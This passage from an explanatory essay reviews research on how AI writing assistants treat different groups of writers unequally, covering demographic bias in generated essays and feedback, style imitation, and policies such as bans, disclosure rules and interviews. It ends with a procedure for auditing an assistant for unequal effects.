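For texts about other people, developers can offer suggestions that run against a stereotype, but writers accept only some of them.

### Telling the assistant who is writing

Warnings and reranking would not fix an assistant whose default style suits some groups better than others. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) used classifiers trained on real admissions essays to guess applicants' backgrounds from AI-written essays. The classifiers attributed 74 to 90% of the AI-written essays, depending on the model that wrote them, to applicants with college-educated parents. They attributed 60 to 95% to private-school applicants, although 85% of the real applicants had gone to public schools. As with the speeches from Congress, classifiers trained on human writing may misjudge AI text,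 but the results fit those of Alvero's team.

*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested an obvious remedy, telling the model about the writer's background, and found that it did little to make AI essays resemble those of real people from the same group. The study compared essays by about 30,000 applicants to a selective university with eight models' answers to the same application questions. The models answered with or without a description of the applicant, which covered characteristics such as sex, race and whether they would be the first in their family to go to college. The AI essays written with and without the description were more like each other than like the human essays.

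The models copied words from the description into the essays. A first-generation student could therefore get an essay that mentions their background but is written in the same style as everyone else's.

Even a model that knew exactly how a group writes on average would know little about one member of it. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by *d* standard deviations, membership accounts for this share of the variance among individuals:

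$$\frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4}$$

Women in Congress used more social words than men (*d* = 0.36), but gender accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often members used them. The rest was variation among women and among men. An assistant that gave every woman the average woman's style would therefore still remove the differences among women.

The result can also be a stereotype instead of a true average. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models for feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. They submitted each essay several times, sometimes adding one sentence about the student. When this sentence described the student as an English language learner, the feedback contained more words such as "spelling" and "tense" and fewer such as "evidence" and "counterargument". Feedback for students described as Hispanic also focused more on correct English. The models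 used "love" and "empathy" more with students described as girls, and one model told a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" to "show self-respect".

Tan and colleagues picked the 20 words most typical of feedback for language learners. These words rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the feedback when the researchers told the models that the student was a language learner. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback they then measured. But the essays were identical, so the label alone must have shifted the feedback from the argument to the grammar. A real language learner might want help with grammar, but would also need to know that the argument lacked evidence.

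The models in that study were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models. Names associated with a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

Assistants may also adapt to a writer's group when the writer hasn't mentioned it. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o guessed the writer's first-language background for at least 97% of essays and was right about 79 to 86% of the time. It guessed the writer's gender for no more than 13%. Non-native speakers are therefore more exposed than women to such adaptation, though the study didn't test whether GPT-4o writes differently for them.

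In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), changing only the age or gender that a user gave to a coding assistant altered the design, the sample text and the structure of the code. A user study suggested that people often miss some of these choices. The paper recommends that assistants show users how they personalise their output and let them adjust it.

### Giving the assistant a sample

Giving a model a sample of the person's own writing avoids the need for a label. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five texts by each of 400 people, along with a summary of what to write next. The models came fairly close to the person's style in news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts, and more samples helped only a little. If one group writes more informally than another, the models would probably imitate its style less well.

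Imitating an individual's writing is still hard for newer models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2, on product reviews by 100 people with unusually consistent styles. Most failed to match the reviewers' styles. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied many sentences and phrases from the samples.

The models did better when an author's samples were more consistent. This could disadvantage people who switch between ways of writing, such as someone who uses African American English with friends and standard English with a manager. They might get better results by giving the assistant only samples written for the same kind of reader, but the study didn't test this.

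Personalisation can make people feel more ownership of AI-assisted text, even when the imitation is imperfect. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. They felt less ownership of the AI-assisted texts, by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, though part of this drop may reflect the different tasks. The half who got suggestions based on a sample of their own writing felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others on the same tasks.

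They also took about 5 percentage points more of their text from the AI. Personalised suggestions may therefore reduce the alienation that some groups report, but also lead them to write less themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured how people felt about the text, not how closely it matched their style. The two can differ, as they did when people edited AI drafts by hand.

Collecting samples of a person's writing also raises a privacy problem. Federated training is meant to address this by using many people's devices to train a shared model without pooling their texts. But according to *FAVoR* (2026), this can make the model better at continuing texts in general while losing what distinguishes one author from another. The paper proposes training a small component for each author's style and keeping it out of the shared model.

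### What writers can do themselves

Writers can limit the distortion by giving the assistant a full paragraph instead of bullet points, as the British study showed. More specific instructions can also help. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analysed 6,875 essays and found that AI improved their quality but made their structure more alike in some respects. With more specific prompts, the same model made the essays' depth of argument more varied instead of more alike.

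Both remedies demand the most from people who find writing hard. Someone who turns to AI because they can't produce a good paragraph gains little from advice to write one first. In the Argentinian experiment, more educated users already gave the assistant more detailed instructions, so general advice about prompting might mostly help people who need it less. Editing a finished draft by hand takes time and restores only part of a person's style.

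### Bans

Employers and universities can't control the assistant, but they can decide whether applicants may use it. There is little evidence that bans prevent use. Most applicants to the policy master's programme ignored its ban in 2025. Academic journals' policies also seem to have failed to curb AI-assisted writing, according to a study by He and Bu (2026) that Röttger and colleagues cite.

A ban that many people ignore mainly burdens those who obey it, especially those whose writing would improve most with AI. At the policy programme, these were probably the international applicants. They had to write without AI or risk the penalty that AI-written essays seemed to attract. Applicants who don't use AI can also be penalised if their writing looks AI-generated.

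A total ban also treats different kinds of help alike. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* cites a survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used generative AI to help write their personal essays, but only 6% of all applicants had used it to produce a final draft. A rule that bans AI drafting but allows language correction would be easier on people writing in a second language. But a university would need to tell the two apart to enforce the rule fairly, and detectors often flag text that AI has only lightly edited.

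### Disclosure rules

A disclosure rule lets people use AI as long as they say so, but readers and writers disagree about when disclosure is necessary. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026), 727 Americans each read a short description of a text written with AI. They imagined themselves as either the text's reader or its writer and judged disclosure either necessary or unnecessary. The descriptions varied in how the writer had used AI, and none involved breaking a rule.

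Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of finding disclosure necessary. If 60% of readers thought it necessary, for example, about 23% of writers would.

This figure doesn't describe every kind of AI use. The researchers' model lets the gap vary, and 79.7% applies when the writer made little effort, let the AI take the lead, couldn't have produced a similar text alone and didn't copy the AI's words directly. If the writer instead steered the AI towards a clear goal, the model's coefficients make the gap almost vanish:

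$$1 - e^{-1.593} = 0.797, \qquad 1 - e^{-1.593 + 1.547} = 0.045$$

Averaging the coefficients over all kinds of use gives odds about 52% lower for writers. Writers and readers disagree most when the AI took the lead, which is also when readers most want to know about it.

Readers' views on disclosure could also burden weaker writers more. The odds that readers found disclosure necessary were about twice as high when the writer couldn't have written something similar without AI. By this standard, someone still learning English would have more of a duty to disclose than a fluent native speaker who used AI in the same way.

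A voluntary disclosure rule might have a similar effect. In the same study, people who were confident in their own writing were less likely to think disclosure was necessary, though Fang and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. If people act on these views, less confident writers will disclose more often and so face more of the penalty that disclosure can bring.

Fear of that penalty also affects whether writers disclose AI use. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) list several likely influences, including the chance of detection, punishment for hiding AI use, expected stigma and how often other people disclose. A group that expects harsher judgement has more reason to stay silent, though fear of false accusations would give it more reason to document everything. It isn't clear which motive is stronger.

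A fairer rule would ask everybody the same specific questions, such as whether AI corrected the language, suggested ideas or wrote the draft. Fang and colleagues prefer this kind of detailed statement to a simple label, and suggest that software could prepare it from a record of how the person used the tool. An employer could also hide the statements from the people who rate the texts. It could then check for rule-breaking without exposing honest applicants to a penalty that may be larger for some groups.

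### Interviews and supervised tasks

Employers can also rely less on writing that applicants do at home, and some may already do so. Röttger and colleagues didn't compare the alternatives, so we can only infer which groups each would burden.

In an interview, an employer hears the applicant's accent and can usually guess their age, so interviews remove any protection that writing with AI gives against prejudice about people's backgrounds. Interviews are also harder to attend for people who live far away or care for someone. Judging applicants by past work and personal recommendations favours those who are already established.

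A supervised writing test without AI treats everyone alike but brings back gaps that AI narrows, such as the one between more and less educated people. The test is reasonable if the job requires people to write unaided. Otherwise, it excludes some applicants for lacking a skill they won't need.

An employer who expects staff to use AI could give every applicant the same assistant and a problem to solve. This would remove differences in access and let the employer judge the solution as well as the prose. But applicants who rarely use chatbots, including many older people, would be at a disadvantage unless they had time to practise.

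### How to audit an assistant

An organisation can test whether an assistant affects groups of writers unequally before adopting it. The following procedure combines the strongest features of the experiments described so far.

1. Choose the groups and one or two main outcomes before collecting any data, such as clarity or willingness to interview the writer. Decide whether to compare effects in points, percentages or odds. Ask the writers what they want readers to notice about them, since a change that one person welcomes may misrepresent another.

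2. Collect a text from every writer before they see the assistant. This shows how the groups' writing differs to begin with and provides a sample of each person's style.

3. Have everyone write two more messages of similar difficulty, one alone and one with the assistant. Randomly choose which message gets the assistant and which comes first. Let people edit or reject its text as they normally would, and record the time they spend.

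4. Give the messages to readers who don't know that AI was involved or which group the writer belongs to. Several readers should rate each message, and nobody should see both messages by the same person.

5. For each writer, subtract the rating without AI from the rating with it. Then compare the average difference in one group with the average difference in the other, and report the gap with its confidence interval. If the two groups are equally large, individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ and a writer's two ratings have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is

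$$\frac{2\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose each person writes one message with AI and one without, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5. A study then needs about 500 writers for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between two groups in the effect of AI. If each person wrote only one message, with or without AI, it would need about 2,000.

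6. Measure use and penalties separately. A survey or usage records can show how many people in each group use the assistant when nobody asks them to. For penalties, show new readers the same texts with randomly assigned names and statements about AI use, and ask whether they suspect AI and whether they would interview the writer. Report these results beside the ratings from step 4 without merging them into one score, because a group could gain the most in clarity and still lose interviews through suspicion.
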